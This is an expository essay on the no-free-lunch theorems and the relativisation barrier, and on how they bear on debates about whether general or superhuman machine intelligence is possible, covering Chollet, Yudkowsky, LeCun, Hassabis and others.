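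Suppose a proof that P and NP differ used only steps that work with every oracle. The same steps would prove that P^A and NP^A differ, but these are equal, so no such proof exists. Likewise, no proof that P equals NP can use only such steps, because P^B and NP^B differ. Computer scientists call this the *relativisation barrier*.

One choice for A is an oracle that solves every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. A computer with that much memory can try every possible hint in turn, erasing each before the next, and can compute the oracle's answers itself. So A already solves every problem in NP^A, and hints give no advantage.

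It is hard to determine whether the set B contains any string of n binary digits. A computer that receives such a string as a hint can confirm the answer with a single query. Baker and his colleagues built B in stages to ensure that no computer can answer quickly without a hint.

1. List all the polynomial-time programs that can consult an oracle, and take the next one.
2. Choose a length n so large that the program's running time is less than 2^n, the number of strings of that length. If it runs for n³ steps, n = 20 is enough, because it can then make at most 8,000 queries about 1,048,576 strings. The length must also be large enough not to disturb earlier stages.
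3. Run the program on the question for length n, and answer "no" whenever it asks about a string of that length.
4. If the program concludes that B contains no such string, put one that it never asked about into B. If it concludes that B does contain one, leave them all out.

Every program on the list gets at least one question wrong. Droste and his colleagues used much the same method to construct a function whose maximum is hard for a search algorithm to find.

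The barrier matters because a standard method of proof, *diagonalisation*, usually works with every oracle. It constructs something that disagrees with every item on a list, as Putnam's sequence disagrees with a learner. According to the lecture slides *Computational Complexity*, such proofs depend only on the facts that strings can represent programs and that one machine can efficiently simulate another. Both facts remain true with any oracle. Diagonalisation proves that some problems solvable in exponential time lie outside P, and this result holds with every oracle, so it passes the test.

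Baker and his colleagues report a result by Kurt Mehlhorn that the oracles that make the two classes equal form a meagre set, so A is highly unusual in that sense. But A alone is enough to establish the barrier, because a proof that works with every oracle would have to work with A too.

The second case depends on how the machine gets information from the oracle. Suppose a machine, instead of asking questions, has to read through a tape that lists the oracle's strings in order. Paul Morris pointed out that if P equals NP, the two classes are then equal for every oracle. With this kind of machine, finding an oracle like B would therefore prove that P and NP differ.

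The barrier means researchers should look for a proof with a step that fails when one adds an oracle. It doesn't show that P equals NP, or that the question has no answer. Baker and his colleagues thought studying specific, natural problems was more promising than general constructions.

### Wolpert's use of the test

Wolpert, whose theorem supplies the first line of the disputed argument, has himself used the test against the "Bayesian Occam's razor", an argument that probability theory by itself favours simple hypotheses. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) explains that a flexible model can fit many possible data sets, so it has to spread its probability over all of them and may give little to the one that occurred. This is why Laplace's rule did slightly worse than 50-50 on the record with 50 heads.

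*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) concludes that this effect builds Occam's razor objectively into model comparison. On this view, even if every model has the same prior probability, however complex it is, the simplest model that predicts the data correctly will still end up the most probable.

Wolpert's *On The Bayesian Occam Factors Argument For Occam's Razor* (1993) set out to reduce that argument to absurdity. Wolpert later summed up the objection by saying that the same kind of reasoning can make *any* algorithm superior to any other, if one redefines the models appropriately.

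The earlier example with the numbers from 0 to 18, where the inputs 4, 8 and 11 have outputs 4, 8 and 11, shows how this can happen. Someone gives equal probability to two models, one containing all 361 straight lines and the other all 130,321 cubics, and equal probability to the functions within each model. One in 361 lines fits the data, compared with one in 6,859 cubics, so the data are 19 times as probable under the model with the lines. The predicted output at 0 is then 0, with a probability of about 95 percent.

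We can replace the lines with the 361 functions of the form x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀. Exactly one of these, the contrived function f₂, also fits the data. Every number in the calculation stays the same, but the predicted output at 0 is now 9, again with a probability of about 95 percent.

The two predictions can't both be right, and the mistake is the premise that giving the models equal probabilities is neutral. In the first comparison, each line starts with 362 times the probability of any cubic that isn't a line. The data only eliminate functions that don't fit, so the line is favored because it started out more probable. This supports Wolpert's diagnosis that such arguments contain a hidden assumption about which problems are likely.

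The physicist David MacKay, whose textbook is among the works that Wolpert criticises, defended a more careful version in a 2011 blog discussion, *David MacKay and Occam's Razor*. He agreed that people should use the models they believe in, however large, and should not arbitrarily bias them towards simplicity. Honest Bayesian calculation would then embody the razor automatically. MacKay can therefore reject the second comparison, because hardly anyone believes in a model made up of those 361 cubics. But that reply relies on a belief about which functions are plausible, which is the assumption Wolpert wanted people to state. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* similarly concedes that simplicity depends on how one represents a problem.

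Wolpert objects to the claim that probability theory alone justifies Occam's razor. His objection gives nobody a reason to predict 9, and someone who thinks straight lines are common in the problems she faces can go on predicting 0.

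## The argument against general machine intelligence and the reply from human brains

Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, argued against the idea of an *intelligence explosion* in a 2017 essay. In this scenario, people build an AI that is slightly better than humans at solving problems in general. It designs a better AI, which designs a better one still, and machines soon far surpass human intelligence. Yudkowsky's reply for MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes the essay passage by passage, and the no-free-lunch theorem comes up early.

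### From the theorem to the explosion

Chollet writes that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence". He says we know this from the no-free-lunch theorem, which he takes to state that "no problem-solving algorithm can outperform random chance across all possible problems". He concludes that intelligence makes sense only with respect to a specific problem. He says an octopus is good at being an octopus, just as a human is good at being human. He doubts that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive for more than a few days, because the brain comes prepared for hands that grab and eyes in a moving head.

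The whole argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Averaged over all possible problems, no problem-solving algorithm does better than chance.
2. A general intelligence would have to do better than chance over all possible problems.
3. So there is no general intelligence, and every intelligence is specialised.
4. How well a specialised intelligence does depends on its body, upbringing and surroundings as well as its brain.
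5. So nobody can make it arbitrarily more intelligent by improving the brain alone.
6. An intelligence explosion would require exactly that.
7. So there will be no intelligence explosion.

The second line is the linking premise, which Chollet leaves unstated. Without it, the theorem has no bearing on whether general intelligence exists. The first line also needs the word "averaged", which he omits. The last four lines depend much less on the theorem, and Chollet supports them with other evidence, such as children who grew up in the wild and could no longer learn language, and people with very high IQs who don't solve major problems.

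### What the critics replied

In his blog post *Quickies* (2017), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the no-free-lunch theorem trivial, since it only means that nobody can beat brute-force search on random instances of an optimisation problem. He thought it a bad sign that anyone would cite it to show something about the limits of AI. He found valuable criticisms elsewhere in the essay, but nothing close to what computer scientists expect of an impossibility proof. He also thought near-certainty on the other side was unwarranted, and said he didn't know how many human abilities machines might match with a few more orders of magnitude of computing power.

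Yudkowsky rejected the linking premise. He argued that a mind should be judged by how well it does in our world, where some predictors work in far more situations than others, as he showed with Laplace's rule. In his view, people have walked on the Moon because humans solve a more general problem than octopuses do. Their intelligence worked there because the Moon has something in common with the Earth. Human intelligence would stop working if an electron's next measured charge had nothing to do with its last one, but a machine does not have to work in such a universe.

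Several other sources give the same answer. AISafety.info notes that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) has to perform well in only one universe. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats the theorem as a possible objection to any formal account of intelligence, and answers that intelligence is suited to problems in worlds with regularities. *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?* (2021) calls the average over all inputs silly, because any label that means something to people, such as "cat", correlates with what is in the picture.

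Arbital adds a reply that doesn't depend on any view about which problems matter. An argument that a no-free-lunch theorem rules out machine intelligence proves too much, because the same reasoning would apply to a human brain as a physical system. Human intelligence works, so no such theorem can prevent an intelligence from working at least that well. Arbital still accepts some impossibility results. The second law of thermodynamics rules out perpetual-motion machines, and when applied to a brain, it correctly implies that the brain can't run forever without food.

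We can write the two cases side by side, as Speaks did for God and the island.

| | Machines | Brains |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem | Averaged over all possible problems, no machine beats chance. | Averaged over all possible problems, no brain beats chance. |
| Linking premise | A generally intelligent machine would have to. | A generally intelligent brain would have to. |
| Conclusion | No machine is generally intelligent. | No brain is generally intelligent. |

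Whether the conclusion about brains is false depends on what "generally intelligent" means. If it means beating chance over all possible problems, the conclusion is true, and some people, including Chollet, accept that humans are not general. The argument against machines then succeeds too, but it doesn't rule out a machine that could do everything people do. If the term means competence over a very wide range of problems that arise in our world, humans have it and the conclusion about brains is false. The linking premise is then false too, because being widely competent in this world doesn't require beating chance over all possible problems.

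Yudkowsky's version of the test avoids this ambiguity by comparing humans with chimpanzees. If a lack of general intelligence kept machines from far surpassing humans, it would also have kept humans from far surpassing chimpanzees. Chollet can't accept that conclusion, however he defines general intelligence, because people build rockets and chimpanzees don't.

### Equal on average, far ahead in this world

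The comparison with chimpanzees doesn't contradict the theorem, even though the theorem gives humans, chimpanzees and random guessing the same average. The weak ovens from the section on search show why. On these ovens, every setting hotter than a good one is also good. A cook who starts at the hottest setting therefore does better on them than one who picks a setting at random, but the two cooks tie over all eight possible ovens.

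The same thing holds for any search algorithm a. If N is the number of possible functions, its expected lead over random search is

Σ (P(f) − 1/N) · (score of a on f − score of random search on f).

By the theorem, the differences in score add up to zero over all functions, so subtracting 1/N from each function's probability doesn't change the lead. If every function has probability 1/N, the lead is zero. Otherwise, it depends on whether *a* does well on the functions that are more likely in the world. The theorem allows any lead up to a perfect score, because for any single problem there is a rule with the answer built in.

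In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet counts human intelligence among the algorithms that perform equally well when averaged uniformly over all problems, and grants that the problems of our universe do not follow a uniform distribution. One of his examples is the travelling salesman problem. When people look at a map with a few points, they find a nearly shortest round trip in a time that grows roughly in proportion to the number of points. When asked for the *longest* trip instead, they do worse than the very simple rule of always going next to the farthest unvisited point.

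Ten towns allow 181,440 different round trips, so a random choice would rarely be a good one. People do much better because they use perceptual abilities that evolved for navigation. If the length of each round trip were assigned at random, looking at the map would not help them. Humans are not the best possible optimisers, even on small problems, but they do far better than chance on familiar ones.

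### If the brain is not an algorithm

Wolpert's proofs cover any rule that goes from data to predictions or to the next points to evaluate, whether or not a computer could carry it out. He counts even a scientist who turns experimental data into theories as a learning algorithm. Saying that the theorem is about algorithms and that a brain isn't one therefore doesn't protect the argument.

The diner with three days of oatmeal had 128 possible prediction rules, each with an average error of 1/2. Whether her predictions come from neurons, quantum effects or an immaterial soul, she has to make a prediction in each position, so her behaviour matches one of the 128 rules or a random mixture of them. Her average error could be lower only if her predictions depended on a bowl she had not yet tasted other than through her data, for example by clairvoyance.

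The theorem for search covers only methods that work from the function's values alone. Humans sometimes fall outside it because they also use other information, such as a map of the towns, but a program can use the map too.

Putnam's theorem, unlike Wolpert's, applies only to computer programs. But by Belot's count, even a mind that no program could imitate wouldn't be the best on every problem.

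Landgrebe and Smith (2026) also defend the idea that brains can do what computers can't, but they don't rely on the no-free-lunch theorems. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, they call themselves strict materialists, so they accept that a brain is a physical system.

1. Computers execute algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
2. Human intelligence comes from a *complex system*, a person in a natural and social environment, in which the possible states and their interactions keep changing.
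3. Mathematics can model such systems only partially and for limited purposes.
4. So no computer program can reproduce what they do.

The formal part of their case is about *ergodicity*. In an ergodic process, the average along one long history equals the average over all possible histories. They borrow an example from Ole Peters in which a bet multiplies a gambler's money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average over all gamblers grows by 5 percent a round, because (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05. But a typical gambler wins about as often as he loses, so his money changes by a factor of

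√(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949

per round. After a hundred rounds, the average gambler has about 130 times his stake, while the typical one has about half a percent of it left.

Guarantees in learning theory usually assume that new cases come from the same source as the training data. Landgrebe and Smith hold that this assumption always fails for people and their surroundings, because both are non-ergodic. Their example, Peters's bet, doesn't establish this, because its odds are the same in every round and anyone could learn them. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that real complex systems are less regular than the bet.

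This argument can't support Chollet's, because it doesn't use the theorem. It is also open to the objection that it proves too much, since people learn from the past too and have no guarantee of doing well if the future comes from a different source. Landgrebe and Smith answer that brains respond adequately to such situations without preparation, and that this is what intelligence is. But if one physical system can do well without a guarantee, the lack of a guarantee doesn't show that a machine can't. They also object that even an exact simulation of a brain couldn't predict an open environment, but the original brain can't either, and it is still intelligent.

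Landgrebe and Smith's remaining claim is that nobody can obtain an adequate model. They say that simulating a brain would require specifying the initial state of roughly 10^26 particles. Perhaps nobody will ever do that, but evolution produced brains without a model of one, and engineers train neural networks without first writing equations for the behaviour they want. Landgrebe and Smith regard trained networks as partial models that can't cover all of human ability. They may be right, but the number of particles in a brain is not evidence that they are.

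### If evolution gave humans a bias that machines lack

A defender of Chollet might grant that the theorem covers brains but point out that evolution has fitted human brains to this world, while a machine starts without their inductive bias. *On the Measure of Intelligence* gives this bias a lot of weight. Chollet argues there that people learn so well *because* they are born with certain assumptions. He relies on a theory in developmental psychology called Core Knowledge, which lists four kinds:

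- The world contains objects that hold together and persist.
- Some objects are agents with goals.
- Small numbers can be compared, added and subtracted.
- Space has distances, directions, insides and outsides.

A defender who appeals to this difference no longer has an impossibility proof. According to the theorem, a learner needs some bias, but the bias can come from evolution, an engineer or earlier training. Chollet himself recommends building the four kinds of knowledge into general AI systems. He also observes that evolution can pass on only limited information, about features of the environment that stay the same for a very long time, and that humans share most of this innate knowledge with other primates. So the innate part may be small enough for engineers to supply. If chimpanzees have it too, it also can't explain much of the difference between them and humans.

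A machine might not need the human bias. Goldblum and colleagues note that a preference for simple answers is enough to learn from data that are simple, and in their tests trained language models showed such a preference. Researchers would need experiments to find out how well that preference fits the full range of problems that people handle.

A bias also doesn't always limit what one can learn later. Yudkowsky suggests that the part of the human brain that controls movement might resemble Laplace's rule starting from a record of 72 heads and 26 tails, which gives heads a probability of 73 percent. If the coin lands heads 7 percent of the time, the rule's estimate falls to about 13 percent after a thousand tosses and to under 8 percent after ten thousand. Yudkowsky leaves open the possibility that this part of the brain is instead stuck at 73 percent, in which case it would never learn to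 control eight arms. Either way, he expects that people at a console could learn to steer an octopus-like robot, just as they learned to drive cars.

### If the argument concerns only superhuman machines

Chollet was arguing against runaway self-improvement, but ordinary human ability is still a fair reply because the theorem has no threshold at the human level. Under the theorem, chimpanzees, humans and machines all have the same average performance over all possible problems, both before and after any improvement. A child who learns arithmetic doesn't raise her average, and humanity didn't raise its own by inventing science. If this average limited self-improvement, it would also prevent people from gaining anything by going to school.

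Peter Erwin, a commenter on Aaronson's post, imagined someone visiting the Earth five million years ago. As far as Erwin could see, Chollet's general argument would have applied just as well then. The visitor could have concluded with equal confidence that intelligence would never let any set of organisms take over the world.

A defender can still rely on the parts of Chollet's case that don't use the theorem. In a 2019 interview with Lex Fridman, Chollet accepted that self-improvement is real and gave the example of science, which leads to better computers and instruments that speed up science. But he said that when one part of a system improves, another becomes the bottleneck. He believes that science therefore consumes exponentially growing resources while its output grows only linearly. As evidence, he cited a study by Michael Nielsen in which experts rated the significance of discoveries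 from the past 100 to 150 years. Their ratings showed that the rate of significant discovery stayed flat.

This argument depends on the evidence about bottlenecks, and the existence of human brains doesn't refute it. In a 2017 blog post, the computer scientist Boaz Barak agreed with parts of the essay, including the point that people who profoundly influenced history seldom did so by intelligence alone. He disagreed about the pace of science, which he thinks has been accelerating because scientists use their results to get further results.

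### How far the reply from human brains goes

Human brains show that at least human-level intelligence is physically possible. They don't show that engineers will learn how to build a system with it, or how much more intelligence is possible. *On the Measure of Intelligence* states that there is no a priori reason to treat human cognitive efficiency as an upper bound, but someone who expects machines to far surpass humans still needs evidence that intelligence can go well above the human level.

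Yudkowsky draws some of that evidence from biology. People vary in intelligence only within narrow limits because their brains are all much the same size, speed and design. No one has had a brain 100 times larger than normal, or 10,000 times faster. Even Einstein can't have had much mental machinery that other people lack. If an ability required ten genetic parts, each carried by half the population, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, too few for natural selection to favour the parts. So we can infer little about what a different design could do from the fact that the cleverest people are only somewhat more capable than others.

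Yudkowsky also cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game go by playing against itself. Human players had built up their knowledge of the game over generations, and no single person could have rediscovered it all. AlphaGo Zero surpassed every human player after three days, without studying any human games. This shows that the best human performance isn't a ceiling in every field, but it is weaker evidence about fields where practice is hard to get. In go, the rules are known and a program can generate unlimited games. Chollet argued in 2019 that with unlimited data even a crude learner can master a task by covering nearly every situation in advance. Yudkowsky sees no sharp boundary between learning go and learning to reason or do science, but he grants that someone might be able to argue for one.

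Another argument appeals to speed and numbers. Barak thinks that if someone could simulate a population of even average humans, with more people and at a higher speed, scientific discovery would speed up. Yudkowsky guesses that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster, their field might advance fifty times faster, since they would still have to wait for some experiments. If waiting takes up a share w of the time now and doesn't get any shorter, the overall gain is a factor of

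1 / (w + (1 − w)/1000).

For progress to be fifty times faster, w, the share of time spent waiting, must be about 2 percent. If waiting takes up half the time, progress less than doubles. Part of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Chollet is therefore about how large w is and how far faster thinkers could reduce it by choosing smaller or better experiments.

Adding more minds may help less than improving one mind. In the game Kasparov versus the World, the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who coordinated their moves online, with four chess masters leading them. Yudkowsky takes this as a sign that human brains don't combine efficiently. This supports his view that one superior mind could outdo a large group.

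### The best case for Chollet

Togelius (2025), who wrote the short book *Artificial General Intelligence*, makes a more careful claim than Chollet did. He thinks nobody can define AGI usefully. He says that if it means a system that can solve every possible problem within a fixed time, the theorem makes it impossible. The time limit is necessary because a search that tries every point will eventually solve any finite search problem. With that limit the claim is right, but it applies equally to people, so it doesn't show that a machine couldn't match them.

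A forum commenter who disagreed with Chollet but tried to put his case as strongly as possible claimed that no intelligent algorithm outperforms random search on *most* problems. This doesn't follow from the theorem. Suppose exactly one of the cook's hundred oven settings is right and he has flour for 99 loaves. If he works upwards from the coolest setting, he will fail only if the hottest one is right. A cook who picks 99 different settings at random has a 99 percent chance of success whichever setting is right. The first cook therefore does one percentage point better in 99 of the 100 possible cases and 99 points worse in the other. As with cross-validation and its opposite, the wins and losses balance only when weighted by size.

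*No free lunch theorem is irrelevant*, a forum post, suggests what people may mean when they cite the theorem. For any particular task, someone can probably build an algorithm that does better than a general one using the same memory and computing time. For example, a chess program with a stored table of good openings can beat a general game-playing program of the same size. This is plausible, but it is a claim about limited resources, not about an average over all problems, and it leaves open how much better the specialist will be. With more resources, one can combine many specialists in a single system, and each task leaves less room for improvement, since no system can get more than 100 percent of sums right. Humans have the same weakness, since a pocket calculator beats anyone at multiplying large numbers, yet they can do far more things than a calculator can.

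Sceptics have a stronger argument that does not rely on the no-free-lunch theorems. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, an online essay, calls the theorems uninteresting because an intelligence only needs to do well in almost all environments, not all of them. It then raises the possibility that making intelligence more general is simply very hard. People with computers, or in organisations, are more general than people on their own, but these combinations also have blind spots, and perhaps all such weaknesses have a common cause. The human brain is not a counterexample, since the difficulty might become severe only beyond the human level. This argument therefore passes the proves-too-much test, unlike Chollet's, but it is an unproven conjecture.

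By 2019, Chollet's stated view allowed for superhuman machines. He still rejected general intelligence in an absolute sense as a goal. He thought anyone who builds or measures an intelligent system has to specify the range of tasks, and that the tasks relevant to humans are the only range we can meaningfully approach for now. He allowed that machines might eventually match people over that range, learn more efficiently than people do, or cover a wider range.

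## The view that humans are not general either

Someone who thinks general machine intelligence is impossible can answer the objection about human brains by agreeing that humans aren't generally intelligent, just as Sutton accepted that Gaunilo's perfect island exists. Chollet took roughly this position in 2019. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and for years the chief AI scientist at Meta, also holds it, and in December 2025 it led to a public quarrel between him and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

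### How general Chollet thinks humans are

Chollet (2019) compares intelligent systems by the range of unfamiliar situations they can handle. Some can handle only new cases of a task they know, while others can handle surprises across a family of related tasks. People can adapt to tasks across all of human experience. Chollet calls this "generality", but only in a limited sense, because he used humans to define it. He uses *universality* for a wider range, which would include any task that anyone could practically tackle in our universe.

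He points out that the no-free-lunch theorem averages over every possible task, which is more than even universality covers. The theorem therefore doesn't settle whether anything could be universal in his sense. He bases his argument that humans aren't universal on facts about them, several of which Yampolskiy (2021) quotes in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*. People don't have enough working memory to multiply ten-digit numbers, they aren't suited to planning more than a few years ahead, and they can hardly handle spaces of four or more dimensions.

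Chollet thinks that whether human intelligence is universal matters for what AI researchers should aim at. If it were one form of a universal intelligence, they could try to reverse-engineer the brain, and success would achieve the field's goal. If it is instead a broad but ad hoc ability that suits human tasks, the field has no such final goal to reach.

Yampolskiy agrees that humans aren't general. He defines an artificial general intelligence as one that can learn anything another agent can learn. Humans fail this test because a narrow program can predict age and smoking status from an image of the retina, which no person can do. He infers that a true general intelligence would far exceed us and be hard to control. So the claim that humans aren't general is not in itself a reason to expect weak machines.

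Yampolskiy also claims, mistakenly, that an AI would escape the no-free-lunch theorems if it could choose among many algorithms. The theorems also cover methods that choose among algorithms, such as cross-validation.

### The exchange between LeCun and Hassabis

LeCun said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" and that humans only seem general to themselves. Sullivan's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?* quotes LeCun's explanation that we are general over the problems we can imagine, but that there are many we can't. One of his examples was chess, at which machines easily beat people because, he said, a brain doesn't have enough memory to explore many lines of play.

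Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with *universal* intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had defined universal intelligence in 2007 as the ability to achieve goals across all computable environments, meaning those a program could simulate. Hassabis granted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the problems it is learning, but said the architecture of a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He considers brains and AI foundation models approximate Turing machines, which are idealised computers that can run any program. He also thought it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could have invented chess at all.

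Hassabis's standard conflates carrying out a program with learning one from data. A patient person with unlimited paper can carry out any program she is given. But Putnam proved that no program can learn every computable sequence, even with unlimited time and memory. If a brain is approximately a Turing machine, there are computable patterns that it would never learn from examples alone. (Solomonoff induction would learn them all, but no computer can run it.) So Hassabis is right only if someone may supply the program, rather than a single learner having to find every program by itself.

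Neither ability is necessary for general intelligence in the ordinary sense of wide competence in our world.

### Counting the functions a finite system can compute

In a 2019 interview, AI Podcast Clips' *Yann LeCun*, LeCun explained the mathematics behind his claim about problems we can't imagine. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. If each fibre is either on or off, there are 2^1,000,000 possible inputs. A rule for recognising something answers yes or no to each input, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible rules. LeCun said that the visual cortex can compute only a tiny fraction of these rules, and concluded that humans are "ridiculously specialized".

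The same count works for any system with a limited amount of storage.

1. Suppose that everything adjustable about a system fits into k bits. The system can then be in at most 2^k different states.
2. In any one state it gives one definite answer to each input, so it computes one function.
3. With n yes-or-no features there are 2^n inputs and 2^(2^n) functions. However the system learns, it can end up computing at most 2^k of them.
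4. The share it can compute is therefore at most 2^(k − 2^n). To be able to compute them all, it needs at least one bit of storage for every possible input.

The diner's bowls had three features, which made eight kinds of bowl and 256 target functions. With only five bits of memory, she could represent at most 32 of these functions, or one in eight. The storage needed to cover every function doubles with each added feature.

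| Yes-or-no features | Possible inputs | Storage needed to cover every function |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 1 byte |
| 10 | 1,024 | 128 bytes |
| 20 | about 1 million | about 131 kilobytes |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | about 137 gigabytes |
| 60 | about 1.2 × 10^18 | about 144 petabytes |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10^30 | about 1.6 × 10^29 bytes |

The argument is correct, but it applies to every finite system, so it can't distinguish humans from machines. Suppose a brain stores 10^15 bits. With 100 features, it can compute at most about 2^(−1.3 × 10^30) of the functions. For a machine with a billion times as much storage, the exponent is the same to within one part in a million. The share for a chimpanzee is also practically zero. Since all three get almost the same score, the measure isn't useful for judging what any of them can do.

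Nearly all the functions that humans fail to learn have no pattern. Someone who calls humans specialised because of these failures is using the word in a sense that has little to do with being bad at anything.

LeCun's other example shows specialisation in a more ordinary sense. He imagines cutting an infant's optic nerve and reconnecting the fibres in a random but fixed order. He is sure the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because the visual cortex mainly connects fibres that carry neighbouring points of the image. He is probably right, but people can work around limits of this kind. Neighbouring points tend to have similar brightness, so an engineer who recorded the scrambled signals could work out which fibres carry neighbouring points and build a device to restore their order.

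### The 2026 proposal to drop the term

LeCun returned to the subject in a paper with three colleagues, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). The paper argues that humans are specialists in what mattered for their survival, and that they fail to notice this because they can't perceive their own blind spots. It argues that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since it isn't difficult to write a program that plays far better.

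This example shows that humans are not the best possible chess players, but it doesn't settle whether they are general. Sullivan reports the objection that a creature can be a generalist without being the best at anything. By the standard applied to Carlsen, today's strongest chess program would also count as bad at chess once someone wrote a much stronger one.

Goldfeder and colleagues reject most definitions of artificial general intelligence. They say that definitions referring to human abilities or valuable work aren't truly general, and that definitions covering everything computable aren't feasible. For the second claim they cite Wolpert and Macready's no-free-lunch theorem, which they summarise as saying that no single algorithm works best for every problem.

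Putnam's theorem is better support than the averaged no-free-lunch theorem for the claim that no agent succeeds everywhere, because it is about computable sequences and does not rely on an average. The averaged theorem gives every function equal weight, while Legg and Hutter's measure gives more weight to simpler environments, so agents can get different scores on it. One agent can therefore be more universally intelligent than another, even if none succeeds everywhere.

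*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) extends the theorem to conclude that every notion of general learning depends on a distribution of tasks. This is true of average scores, but Putnam and Belot showed that for any learner there is another that masters everything the first does and more. The second is more general than the first under any distribution, though many pairs of learners can't be ranked this way.

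Goldfeder and colleagues also make an argument from finite energy. If a system spreads energy E evenly over N tasks, each task gets E/N, which approaches zero as N grows. A system that spends the same energy on a few tasks should therefore do better on them.

The conclusion follows if the tasks have nothing in common, but most tasks that people care about share some structure. Suppose each of ten tasks requires 90 units of training on knowledge common to all ten, and 10 units on knowledge specific to that task. Ten separate specialists need 10 × (90 + 10) = 1,000 units. One system that learns all ten tasks needs 90 + 10 × 10 = 190. With the same 1,000-unit budget, it has 810 units left for further improvement. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that shared structure can help, but add that tasks can interfere with one another when one network learns them together, which is called *negative transfer*.

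A learner also doesn't have to divide its energy among all tasks in advance. A person who moves to Lisbon can learn Portuguese without having set aside effort for every language in the world. Goldfeder and colleagues base their own proposal on this kind of adaptation. They want to replace artificial general intelligence as the field's goal with *superhuman adaptable intelligence*, a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and to perform useful tasks outside the human range. They would measure it by how fast it acquires new skills.

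This goal is more demanding than some of the definitions it is meant to replace, because it requires a system to surpass humans at everything they do. It also leaves open which tasks are useful. Goldfeder and colleagues regard that as a separate debate, but if two systems each learn faster on different tasks, one can't say which is more adaptable overall without deciding how much each task counts.

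### Trade-offs that come from limited resources

The energy argument depends on a limit that more energy would relax, whereas the no-free-lunch theorem holds however much memory or computing power a system has, because neither changes its average performance over all possible problems. So the theorem doesn't support the claim that a system has to give up one skill for another because it lacks energy, memory or time, and that claim needs other evidence or arguments.

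In a 2017 essay on his site The Intrinsic Perspective, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel grants that the no-free-lunch theorems consider all possible problems without regard to how likely they are. He therefore relies on a looser "No Free Lunch principle", drawn mainly from evolution. An organism fitter in every environment than whatever lives there now would have to tolerate more heat than bacteria at deep-sea vents, hunt better than a pack of orcas and multiply faster than any microbe. One can define such a creature, but evolution can't produce it, because a change that helps in one environment usually hurts in others. Hoel thinks the same holds for minds. In his view, a generalist would lose to specialists that give up some abilities to improve others, so a superintelligence that excels at everything is impossible.

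In reply, *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* argues that many limits on human intelligence come from biology. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, a larger brain uses more energy, and much smaller neurons would start to fire at random. It also notes that people who are strong in one mental ability tend to be strong in others, whereas Hoel's principle suggests that strength in one should mean weakness in another.

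The correlation between mental abilities is weaker evidence against trade-offs than it looks. Families with bigger houses also tend to have more expensive cars, even though money spent on a house can't be spent on a car, because some families have more money. Trade-offs between mental abilities could be hidden in the same way. But the correlation does show that some people are better than others at many things at once, so most people can't already be at a limit where every gain requires a loss.

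A reader of Hoel's essay objected by comparing humans with lizards. If every gain in one ability meant an equal loss in another, humans could not be better than lizards at a huge variety of tasks, but they are. This strong form of the principle therefore proves too much. A weaker form survives, in which trade-offs become unavoidable once a system uses its resources as well as possible. The reader accepted that this limit exists but saw no evidence that humans are near it. Similarly, nothing can travel faster than light, but machines can still go far faster than people can run.

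Hoel later added a note to his essay saying he still thinks true superintelligence is impossible. But he concedes that single systems now do well across many tasks without the switching between modules that he had described, and he expects to see human-equivalent general AI in his lifetime.

### Where specialists win and where they don't

Recent results are mixed on whether specialists beat generalists. The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems worth 42 points in total. In 2024 Google DeepMind entered AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, two systems built for mathematics, which together solved four problems and scored 28 points. People first translated the problems into a formal language, and the systems took up to three days to solve some of them. In 2025 a version of Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, solved five problems and scored 35 points, working in ordinary language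 and within the time allowed to human contestants. An experimental general-purpose model from OpenAI also scored 35.

The problems were different in the two years, and Google had given Gemini a collection of good solutions to learn from, so this isn't a clean test of breadth against specialisation. Still, the result is not what we would expect if specialists always won.

Chess shows the opposite. In August 2025 general-purpose language models played a chess tournament on Google's Kaggle platform, and OpenAI's o3 won it. Carlsen, who commented on the final, estimated o3's rating at about 1,200, the level of a casual club player. His own rating peaked at 2,882, and the specialised program Stockfish is rated at about 3,600. The usual formula for a player's expected score against an opponent rated d points higher is

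1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)).

By this formula, Carlsen would score about 1.6 percent against Stockfish, and o3 would score about one point in a million games. These figures are rough because chess programs get their ratings mostly from games against one another.

Specialized models have also done well on proteins. Goldfeder and colleagues cite AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. LeCun (2026) says the models that work well for proteins are "really specialized", though he mentions a hope for more generic ones.

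In other areas, systems with less built-in specialisation have replaced those with more. Ebtekar and colleagues recount how image recognition moved from hand-designed features to convolutional networks, and then to methods that assume even less about images. The computer scientist Richard Sutton calls this pattern the "bitter lesson": in the long run, methods that make better use of computing power outperform those that build in human knowledge. Goldfeder and colleagues agree with him, but say that a future protein model may contain less human knowledge of biology and still benefit from working only on proteins.

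The distinction is reasonable, but they also say that broad models perform best because they specialise internally, since many of them send different queries to different parts of the network. If every successful generalist counts as a collection of specialists, no result could show that specialists lose. Chess raises the same problem, because a general-purpose agent that can run programs could start Stockfish and copy its moves. To make the claim testable, one could give two systems the same training budget, train one only on proteins and the other on many subjects, and compare them on proteins.

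### Words and predictions

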